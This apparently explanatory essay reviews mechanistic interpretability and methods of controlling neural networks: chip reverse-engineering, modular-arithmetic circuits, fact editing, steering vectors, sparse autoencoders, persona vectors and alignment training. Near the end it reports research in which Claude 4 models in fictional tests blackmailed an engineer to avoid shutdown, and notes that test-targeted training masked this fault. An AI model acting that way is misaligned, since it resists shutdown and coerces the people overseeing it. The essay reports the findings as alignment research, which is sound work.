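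Jonas and Kording raise several objections to their own study. One is that brains, unlike the chip, are noisy and evolved, and that a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. They reply that brains share many of the properties that made the chip hard to analyse, such as parts that switch roles, so there is no obvious reason the methods would work better on brains. Another is that they simulated only the start of each game, with nobody playing, and did not control which instructions the chip was running. If the chip had repeatedly done a single addition, the experiments might well have exposed the adder.

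That last objection is serious. Chalfie and colleagues learned a lot from killing neurons in the worm because they tested one simple reflex and used the wiring diagram to choose their targets. The chip experiment is therefore better evidence against ablating parts indiscriminately during complicated behaviour than against ablation in general. Jonas and Kording accept that isolating one computation would help, but point out that this is very hard in a brain.

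### Controlling the chip through its instructions

The study used the simulator to try to understand the chip, but the simulator also shows what a complete description offers someone who wants to control it. It can test any intervention, so the main remaining difficulty, as with any runnable copy, is finding one that works. The simulator runs 1,000 clock cycles a second, while the Atari's processor ran about 1.2 million, so simulating one second of a game takes about 20 minutes. There are about 6.2 million pairs of transistors to try. Most single changes either did nothing or stopped at least one game, so forcing transistors on looks like a poor way to make a specific change, such as giving a player an extra life.

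Programmers control the 6502 chip with instructions and do not need to know which transistors switch. For example, the numbers 169, 5, 24, 105, 3 make the chip put 5 in the accumulator, clear any leftover carry and add 3, which leaves 8. To give a player an extra life in a game, the programmer finds where the game stores the number of lives and changes it. This kind of control relies on a description of the chip at a different level from its wiring.

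The wiring can still help a researcher find that higher level. Each instruction on this chip begins with a number from 0 to 255, so someone without a manual could feed each number to the simulator under various conditions and record what happened to the registers. They would first have to suspect that the chip follows instructions. This illustrates Jonas and Kording's point that better theories would have helped, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

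Instructions are reliable because engineers designed the chip to carry them out the same way in every program. Nobody designed such controls into the worm. Well-timed light on the neuron AIY makes a worm turn, a little like an instruction, but worms can override it when they sense food nearby. Nobody chose the internal steps of trained networks either, so researchers have to find out whether a useful higher-level description exists.

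### A network that adds on a circle

Trained networks are as open to inspection as the simulated chip. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main obstacle to a theory of these networks is complexity, not hidden information. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) cites Chris Olah's comparison of mechanistic interpretability to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program.

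One of the most completely reverse-engineered networks is a small one that adds numbers modulo 113, which means it gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of today's language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It first memorised the training examples and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it learned to do nearly all the sums correctly, a delayed generalisation that researchers call grokking.

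Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles. It uses five "key frequencies", k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and for each one it places the number a at the angle

360° × k × a / 113

At k = 14, after removing full turns, 100 is at about 140.2° and 20 at about 172.0°. Adding the angles gives 312.2°, which is also the angle for 7. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine and combines them using the rule

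cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

For these two angles, the right-hand side is (−0.768)(−0.990) − (0.640)(0.139), or about 0.67, which is the cosine of 312.2°.

The network then gives each possible answer a score based on the cosine of the difference between its angle and the combined angle. The correct answer scores 1 because the difference is zero. A wrong answer may come very close at one frequency, so the network adds the scores from all five. For 100 + 20, the correct answer 7 and the wrong answer 15 score as follows if the frequencies have equal weight, which is only roughly true in the real network:

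| Frequency | Score for 7 | Score for 15 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14, the two answers are almost tied (the score for 15 is 0.998 before rounding), but the other frequencies separate them clearly.

### Predictions from the explanation

If this account is right, removing a key frequency should harm the network and removing other frequencies should not. Nanda and colleagues tested this using the network's loss, a measure of error that is lower when the network gives the correct answers more probability. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the network's output scores raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the removed components had been slightly harmful. They also replaced the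 activity of 433 of the network's 512 neurons with values calculated from short formulas of sines and cosines. The loss rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change.

These predictions about interventions are correct, but they concern only whether the network keeps doing its original task. The explanation also suggests how to change the task. Adding 360° × k / 113 to the combined angle at every frequency k should make the network answer a + b + 1. But a developer could get the same result by relabelling the outputs, without knowing anything about angles. A computer can also check any change on all 12,769 inputs, so the explanation is not essential for predicting side effects in a network this small.

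The explanation is more useful for following the network's training. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do if it used only the five key frequencies. This measure began to improve well before performance on unseen sums did, so the apparently sudden change had been building gradually. They knew which frequencies to track only because they had analysed the finished network, and they could not predict when the change would come. They could influence whether it came at all, because networks generalised in this way only with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, or another technique that discourages memorisation. This fits Lillicrap and Kording's argument that knowing how a network learns is more useful for changing it than knowing its weights.

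*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) extends the account to recurrent networks, which process their inputs one at a time. It reports that they also use a small set of frequencies for modular addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the emergence of such frequencies in two-layer networks to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which features that happen to start with an advantage in the random initial weights come to dominate during training.

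*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier studies found different mechanisms under different training settings. Simple one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are possible input values, while transformers used far fewer. The paper looks for a more abstract algorithm that covers all these cases. Such an algorithm could explain what the networks have in common, but anyone editing one of them would still need to know which frequencies it uses.

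### Two explanations of the same kind of network

Researchers next tried to explain networks that combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Five cards, for example, can be rearranged in 120 ways. The network receives two of these permutations and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Mathematicians call the set of permutations, combined in this way, a group.

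In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the networks multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. A matrix can represent each shuffle, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Matrices can also represent rotations, so the method for modular addition is a special case.

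Two experiments supported this account. Removing the main matrix product from the network's activity raised the loss from almost zero to well above the level of random guessing, and replacing the relevant neurons' activity with the calculated matrix entries lowered the loss by 70%. But otherwise identical networks with different random starting weights learned different sets of matrices, much as circuits differ between individual crabs. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that studying one network is not enough to know the exact circuits in another.

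Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network but concluded that most neurons check for simple facts about the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves the card in position 1 to position 5. Suppose the first shuffle moves that card to position m, and the second moves whichever card is in position n to position 5. The combined shuffle moves the card from 1 to 5 only if m equals n.

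A neuron can check this with addition. It receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the first shuffle, for m = 1 to 5, and the same values with the opposite sign from the second, for n = 1 to 5. If m and n are both 2, it receives 2 − 2 = 0 and stays silent. If m is 2 and n is 4, it receives 2 + 2 = 4 and becomes active, which counts against every answer that moves the card from 1 to 5. The neuron also stays silent when the total is negative, so a second neuron with the signs reversed covers those cases. Checking all 25 pairs of starting and finishing positions is enough to identify the answer. Each check concerns a set of permutations called a coset.

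Stander and colleagues used this account to predict the effects of several interventions in 128 networks. Reversing the signs of both inputs to the neurons left accuracy at 100%, but reversing only one reduced it to 0%. They also predicted that the networks would do better if neurons responded to negative totals as well as positive ones, since one neuron could then do the work of two. This change cut the loss by more than half, an improvement that the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

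They argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits the coset account equally well, because activity that follows cosets also correlates with the matrices, and they could not reproduce the rest of that evidence. Both teams had every weight and could test all 14,400 inputs, so missing data cannot explain why they disagreed about the algorithm.

### Proofs as a test of explanations

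Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter test of an explanation, which is whether it makes it easier to prove that a network is accurate. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all of the about 16.8 million possible lists takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. This proves an average accuracy of 99.92% but doesn't explain how the networks work.

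The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy whichever number gets the most attention. A proof using part of this explanation showed that accuracy was at least 95.3% on average, with about four million times less computation. A shorter proof that relied more heavily on the explanation guaranteed only 70.2%. This figure was lower because the explanation did not capture everything the networks did, not because the networks had become less accurate.

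A proof has to allow for the largest error that the unexplained parts of a network could cause. If the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 3 points, and each of ten unexplained parts can change that lead by up to 0.5 points, the proof fails because together the parts could remove 5 points. It fails even if their effects nearly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues call the accumulation of such errors a key challenge. The problem is likely to be worse in larger networks, which have more parts.

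Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to judge the two accounts of the permutation networks. They found that both earlier teams had identified real properties of individual neurons but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. Their new account describes small sets of points that the permutations rearrange. In the simplest case there are five points, and the network needs 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of points. The account also explains why networks learn some matrices more often than others of the same size, because the less common ones need at least 100 neurons.

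Wu and colleagues turned an account into a proof by building an idealised network that follows the account exactly, then calculating how far the real network could differ from it. If the correct answer leads by 10 points in the ideal network and the differences can reduce this lead by at most 4, the real network must also be right. In 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects, proofs based on the coset account never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. Proofs based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and checking took about a third as long as running every input.

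For roughly half of the networks, the new account also gave no useful guarantee. The researchers inspected these networks and found that many did not follow the account, for example because some of the required pairs were missing, so the failed proofs had exposed gaps in the explanation. But a failed proof does not show that an account is worthless. The coset account correctly describes part of what the neurons do, and the proof may have been needlessly pessimistic.

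Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that could not work the way the coset account describes, and the results went in the same direction as before. Correct predictions about a few interventions are therefore weaker evidence for an explanation than they seem, because a different mechanism may produce the same results. A proof covers every input, which a developer needs when there are too many to test. So far, these proofs cover only very small networks, and they guarantee a network's current accuracy, not the effects of changing it.

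### Language models with few connections

A newer approach is to train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. On average, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well.

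One circuit determines whether the model ends quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. One of its neurons detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the model finds the position marked by the first neuron and copies the value of the second. The circuit has only nine connections. The models could still do the tasks when the researchers held everything outside their circuits at its average activity, but performance fell sharply when they removed only the circuits.

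A second circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the text so far, and outputs two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. The same brackets give a lower average in longer text, so the circuit can fail. For example, if each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.1, two opening brackets among 10 pieces of text average 0.2, and the model correctly closes both. Among 40 pieces, they average 0.05, and the model closes only one.

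Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit, then confirmed that the complete model makes the mistake on long lists. Similarly capable dense models make it too. Their work comes close to completing all four steps from description to control, because they used their explanation to find an input that produces a chosen behaviour. The behaviour is a mistake, but a developer could use the same knowledge to avoid it, for instance by keeping lists short. The researchers needed to understand only this circuit, not the whole model.

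Explaining each circuit took a researcher about a day of work, even though Gao and colleagues had chosen tasks that looked simple. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and the team thinks they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Larger sparse models offer a better trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also trained sparse models to imitate existing dense ones, with connections that translate between the two, but describe those results as preliminary.

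Most of that work explains circuits for chosen tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead asked how many individual weights have a simple role across all the text a model is likely to see. They set one weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. A rule might be "the previous character is a quotation mark and the next item is a word".

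Restoring the weight only where a rule applies has to recover at least 75% of the effect of removing it, and restoring it only everywhere else has to recover no more than 25%. Suppose removal raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If the first restoration lowers the loss to 2.002 and the second lowers it to 2.009, they recover 80% and 10% of the difference, so the rule meets both conditions. The researchers also rejected any rule that covered more than half of the text, because a rule that applied almost everywhere could recover the whole effect without explaining anything. They then checked each rule on ten new samples.

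About 15% of the non-zero weights passed in Gao and colleagues' sparse model, and 9.6% passed in another sparse model. Only 1.5% passed in a dense model with the same architecture as the second sparse model, and only 0.4% passed in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed. Many of the other weights have effects too small to measure reliably, and some may have roles that a short rule can't describe.

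Such rules could be useful for editing a model, because they predict where removing a weight will change its output, though not what the new output will be. Even in the most interpretable of these models, roughly 85% of non-zero weights have no reliable rule. After removing one of those weights, a developer would have to run the edited model on many inputs to find out where its behaviour had changed.

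## Editing and steering language models

Unlike an animal's nervous system, a language model needs no separate simulator, so its developers can test any change on a single input by running the model. They still have to find useful changes among billions of weights and make the effects hold for inputs they have not tried.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and each layer adds updates to these vectors. The updates are computed by attention, which moves information between tokens, and by multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

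### Finding and changing a stored fact

Kevin Meng and colleagues developed a method called causal tracing to find where a model keeps a fact. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", one model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When researchers added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. They then ran the noisy prompt again, but at a few neighbouring layers they copied in the MLP activity from the clean run. If "Seattle" recovers, the copied activity must have carried information about the fact. The score for each location is

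tracing effect = (restored probability − noisy probability) / (original probability − noisy probability)

Restoring the probability to 0.46, for example, would give a tracing effect of about 0.5.

Averaged over many facts, the largest effects came from MLPs in the early and middle layers, so Meng and colleagues designed an editing method, ROME, that changes the weights of one such MLP. ROME treats the weights as a memory in which one vector, the key, retrieves another. In its simplest form, this kind of edit replaces the weight matrix W with

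W′ = W + dkᵀ

where k is the key for a subject such as Paris, scaled to length 1, and d is the desired change in the output. Given k, the new matrix returns the old output plus d. Given a vector at right angles to k, it returns exactly what it did before. If the key for Marseille overlaps with k by 0.3, the output for Marseille changes by 0.3d, so a new belief about Paris may spill over to Marseille. ROME also uses statistics about many other subjects when it calculates the edit.

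Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing shows where to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights, could complete correctly. After tracing each fact, they used ROME to replace it with a false one, for instance that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They made each edit separately at nine layers and scored it by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. Raising the probability from 0.02 to 0.99, for example, would score 0.97/0.98, or 99%.

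In GPT-J, tracing where a fact is stored barely helped predict whether editing a given layer would change it. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits the model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 averaged 99% success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

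Part of the reason may be that ROME nearly always worked. Its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these, the choice of layer explained an average of only 58.5% of the variation in success, and tracing still added at most about three percentage points. Tracing results were most clearly linked to editing success in an artificial task much like tracing itself, where the edited model had to answer a noisy prompt correctly.

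Tracing can correctly locate a fact and still be a poor guide to editing, because every layer adds to the same running total. Suppose "France" finishes with a score of 6, with 5 of that from layer 17, and "Italy" finishes with 1. Tracing would correctly point to layer 17, but an edit at layer 6 that adds 10 to the score for "Italy" would still change the answer, provided the later layers pass it on. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. But they find this puzzling, because swapping a model's layers badly damages it, which implies that later layers need the right information from earlier ones.

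Tracing did help Meng and colleagues narrow the search, much as the wiring diagram helped with the worm's touch circuit. It led them to focus on the MLPs and on the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. But it did not identify the best layer for editing a particular fact. This is evidence against the assumption that locating something is enough to control it. It is weaker evidence about complete descriptions, since an account of how later layers respond to an edit might well make it possible to predict where edits work. The tests also covered only short factual statements in English and two fairly small models.

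### Steering by adding a vector

An edit changes the weights for good. Steering leaves them alone and changes the model's activity while it runs:

h′ = h + αv

Steering adds αv to h, where h is the vector for a token at some layer, v is a direction associated with a concept or behaviour, and α sets the strength. The simplest way to find v is to run the model on texts that contain the concept and texts that do not, average h over each set, and subtract the second average from the first. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), v is (2, 0), and steering with α = 0.5 adds (1, 0) to every h. A negative α moves h in the opposite direction.

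*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many steering methods and found that models got steadily worse at following instructions as the steering strength α increased, whichever method was used. At earlier layers, increasing α made the concept appear more often in the text at first, then less often. In an example from *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) amplified a pattern of activity linked to hair in Google's Gemma 2 model and had it continue the words "She saw a". At a moderate strength it wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess, but at a high strength it wrote "hair" over and over. A large α probably fails because it pushes vectors outside the range that occurs in normal use, which is the range the later layers learned to process.

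### Sparse autoencoders and the Golden Gate Bridge

Subtracting averages works only for concepts that someone has thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that searches a model's activity for features without being told what to look for. Researchers turned to these because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder approximates each activity vector x as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

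x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + b

Each direction d is one feature, z is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. There are far more features than numbers in x. Training rewards the autoencoder for accurate reconstruction and penalises it for each active feature, so only a few are active at once. Researchers, or more often another language model, then label each feature from the texts that activate it most.

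To steer with a feature, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic held its activity at a chosen value c. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the procedure, which also adds back whatever part of x the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Everything except the chosen feature then cancels, leaving

x′ = x + (c − z)d

This is steering by adding the vector d, multiplied by the difference between c and the feature's current activity. If c is 10 and the activity is 2, the procedure adds 8d. If the activity is already 10, it adds nothing.

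In 2024 Templeton and colleagues used a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to make Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet fixate on the bridge. They had identified the feature in a partial map of the model and used it to change the model's behaviour predictably. But the control was poor, because the model brought up the bridge whatever the subject. The demonstration also did not show that the map was necessary, since a user can get a language model to talk about a bridge by asking it to.

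### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench tested steering against exactly that alternative. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each of four settings (two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models) and asked the models to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into their answers. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

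score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Marks of 1, 2 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a model that only repeats "hair" gets zero. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength that worked best on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The averages were:

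| Method | Detection (0.5–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe (a classifier trained to detect the concept) | 0.940 | 0.098 |

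Prompting steered the models best. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of the desired behaviour, came second, and its best version scored 0.741. The autoencoders did poorly. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the automatic labels, which tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas.

Better detection did not lead to better steering. The probe detected concepts almost as well as any method and was one of the worst at steering. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detect a concept greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score. Similarly, the worm's PVM neuron responds to gentle touch, but the escape does not depend on it.

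Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely in the answer. They think this distinction explains much of the autoencoders' failure. One input feature in Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly, as though the previous word had been "primary". Few features score highly in both roles. Input features are common in early layers and output features in late ones, so a label based on the texts that activate a feature may give little information about what the feature does.

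Their test for output features takes one run per feature. They give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the feature and check whether the words associated with it become more likely. Keeping only features that passed a strict version of this test raised the AxBench scores at two layers of the larger Gemma model to 0.546 and 0.470, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported. That brought the autoencoders close to the 0.602 and 0.580 scored by LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

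The gain from the test is smaller than it appears from these figures. When Arad and colleagues repeated the original experiment without filtering, they already got 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they had drawn different instructions. Filtering out features also removes some concepts entirely. In a separate sample from all layers, a much looser threshold removed about 60% of the features. The higher average among the remaining concepts doesn't help a developer whose concept has only an input feature.

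Jørgensen and Hansen instead improved the scores by matching features to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and keeping the 50 best matches. Steering with these features came close to LoRA but not to prompting. They also checked each feature's effect on the output, but omitting this check made only a modest difference, so inaccurate labels may have mattered as much as the choice between input and output features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that picking the features with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour is not the best way to steer.

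Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting is a demanding standard because developers train these models to respond to prompts. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking what a feature does than for running a product. Programmers likewise control the 6502 chip with instructions rather than by forcing its transistors on. Prompts are less dependable than the chip's instructions because nobody designed a model to respond to a given sentence in one fixed way.

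Studying what prompts do inside a model has led to better steering. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt strongly changes the activations at some tokens and hardly affects others, whereas most steering methods apply the same strength at every token. They trained small models to imitate a prompt by setting the steering strength at each token from the activations. This method beat earlier steering methods on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. Here a better description of the mechanism improved control, although it covered only how prompts act, not the whole model.

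According to *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), prompting works about equally well for broad and detailed targets. The effectiveness of steering varies much more with the level of detail, and steering can match or beat prompting when the target is broad.

### Why steering works on some inputs and not others

Steering vectors often work on average but have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this problem in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

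A steering vector computed as an average can fail on individual prompts. Suppose the difference between showing a behaviour and not showing it is +1 along some direction for three prompts in four, and −1 for the fourth. The average difference is +0.5, so adding the steering vector helps with three prompts and pushes the fourth the wrong way. Braun found that vectors were more reliable when the differences between the training examples pointed in similar directions. He concludes that steering fails when a behaviour's internal pattern is too complicated for a single direction to capture.

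Developers may be able to spot such failures in advance. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared examples with and without a behaviour using a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = (distance between the two averages)² / (variance with the behaviour + variance without it)

If the averages are 2 apart and each group has a variance of 1, the ratio is 2²/(1 + 1) = 2. If each variance is 4, the groups overlap much more and the ratio falls to 2²/(4 + 4) = 0.5. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly steering shifted the models' answers, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation in that shift.

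They also built artificial data in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour. In that data, the ratio was high when the calculated vector was close to the true one, so some steering may fail simply because the vector is wrong. But the evidence from real models is only a correlation and comes from multiple-choice questions. The ratio could help a developer decide whether to try steering, but a vector that shifts multiple-choice answers might still spoil longer texts.

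### Vectors for character traits

The same technique can help developers monitor training. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the process of finding a vector can start from a plain description of the trait. The vector is the average activity when the model shows the trait minus the average when it does not.

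A developer can then monitor the trait by measuring how far the model's activity extends along the vector. For example, if the average rises from 0.2 to 1.5 during training on customer conversations, the training may be making the model more sycophantic. Monitoring requires only detection, and the difference between averages was the best detector in AxBench, although it steered rather badly. Persona vectors can therefore be useful for monitoring even when they are weak controls.

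Steering vectors can also limit unwanted changes during training, through a method called preventative steering. The developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains and removes it afterwards. This works because training changes weights only to reduce error. Suppose the training data show sycophancy at a level of 5 and the model starts at 1. If the vector supplies the missing 4, no error remains in that respect, so training leaves the weights behind the trait unchanged and the model returns to 1 when the vector is removed.

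In practice the protection is partial. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data that showed either sycophancy or hallucination (making things up). Without steering, the training raised the models' scores for these traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. With the strongest preventative steering tested, the three models scored 28%, 60% and 76% for sycophancy, and 70–95% for hallucination. The models' writing stayed coherent and their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

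However, some untargeted behaviour did change. The hallucination vector's side effects were larger than its effect on hallucination, and different tests gave conflicting results on the direction of the sycophancy vector's side effects. Tang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Earlier checks of the method had measured only the models' abilities and would have missed such changes. The same problem arose with Li's reinforcement learning agents in worms, because their reward measured distance but not harm to the animal.

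*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) concludes from its tests of persona vectors that researchers should think of them as a description of what training has produced rather than as controls for adjusting a model's behavior.

### Training without a mechanistic account

Developers mostly shape their models through training. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people decide how a model learns but not what it learns, and says that nobody can yet reliably control what these networks do. Recent work at Anthropic shows how much training can shape a model without an account of its internal mechanism.

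In fictional tests where Anthropic's Claude 4 models acted on their own, they sometimes did serious wrong to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, wanted to correct this. They attributed it to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and had hardly covered tool use. They reached this view by changing the training data and test scenarios and observing how the models behaved. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

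Training a model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, and in which the AI behaved well, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values and its reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

Another dataset, in which the AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, did equally well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, although it looked much less like the tests. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had drafted each answer and then rewritten it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, none written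 to resemble the tests, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

Training directly on cases like the tests improved the test results but not those of separate audits, which looked for misbehaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the fault harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

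The same training data can also have different effects on different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained each of two models on documents describing a different set of intended values, then gave both identical training in good behaviour. The models adopted different values. Nobody could have predicted this from the final stage of training alone, but a developer who knows about the effect can use it to influence what a model learns later.

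The best results so far in correcting a broad fault come from choosing training data by experiment, as Lillicrap and Kording's argument about learning rules would suggest. Steering is quicker to apply and easy to undo, and work on persona vectors shows that developers can combine it with training. Kutasov and colleagues did not try to fix the same fault by steering, so this is not a direct comparison of the two methods.

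Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why documents about the constitution taught the model more effectively than the same content presented as chat, though a mechanistic account might explain it. They acknowledge that such gaps in their understanding limit their ability to predict how the training will work in new settings, and that their tests cannot rule out situations in which even Claude Opus 4.5 would cause serious harm.

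## Forecasts that interpretability will make AI systems controllable

People who expect mechanistic interpretability to make AI models much safer have different uses in mind. Some want to detect faults inside a model, and others want to repair them. The most ambitious proposal is to set the model's goal directly.

### Pointing a model's search at a new goal

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) assumes that a capable model contains a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal and looks for ways to reach it. He also assumes that the model has an internal concept of something its developers would like it to aim for, such as what the user intends. Developers would locate both and rewire the search process to use that concept as its goal.

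If this worked, they would no longer have to worry that training had given the model an unintended goal. Interventions would also be easy to find, because one kind of edit could produce many behaviours. Wentworth gives no date for this, and he admits that people would still have to choose a good goal. He does not think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, because a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

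The route-finding algorithm A* shows what a search process that people can redirect might look like. It ranks each partial route by

distance travelled so far + estimated distance remaining

In a maze, the estimate can be the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring the walls. If someone moves the exit, the same rule gives a new estimate, so the program still works. Wentworth expects trained models to have general methods of this kind.

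Critics in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* expect models to rely on shortcuts that suit only one goal. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, judges positions by whether they are likely to lead to a win. Someone who wanted it to collect the most pawns would have to replace those judgements and probably recompute its endgame tables. Another critic points out that a model may consider only ten plans and choose the best. Most of its skill would then be in coming up with those ten plans, and changing the goal it uses to choose among them would not change the plans themselves.

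*Searching for Goals* describes a test of Wentworth's idea on a small agent in a simple simulated world. The researchers could at least partly redirect the agent's reflexes towards other goals, but found no long-range planning that they could redirect. A small agent may not need to plan far ahead, so this result is weak evidence about larger models.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth's plan still ended with retargeting the search. He thinks interpretability first needs a theory of which summaries of a complicated system are useful to any observer, and he was working on one. His main example is a gas. After a short time, its energy, volume and number of particles are all that anyone can use to predict it. He thought the question of how a network represents such summaries was still wide open.

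### A brain scan for language models

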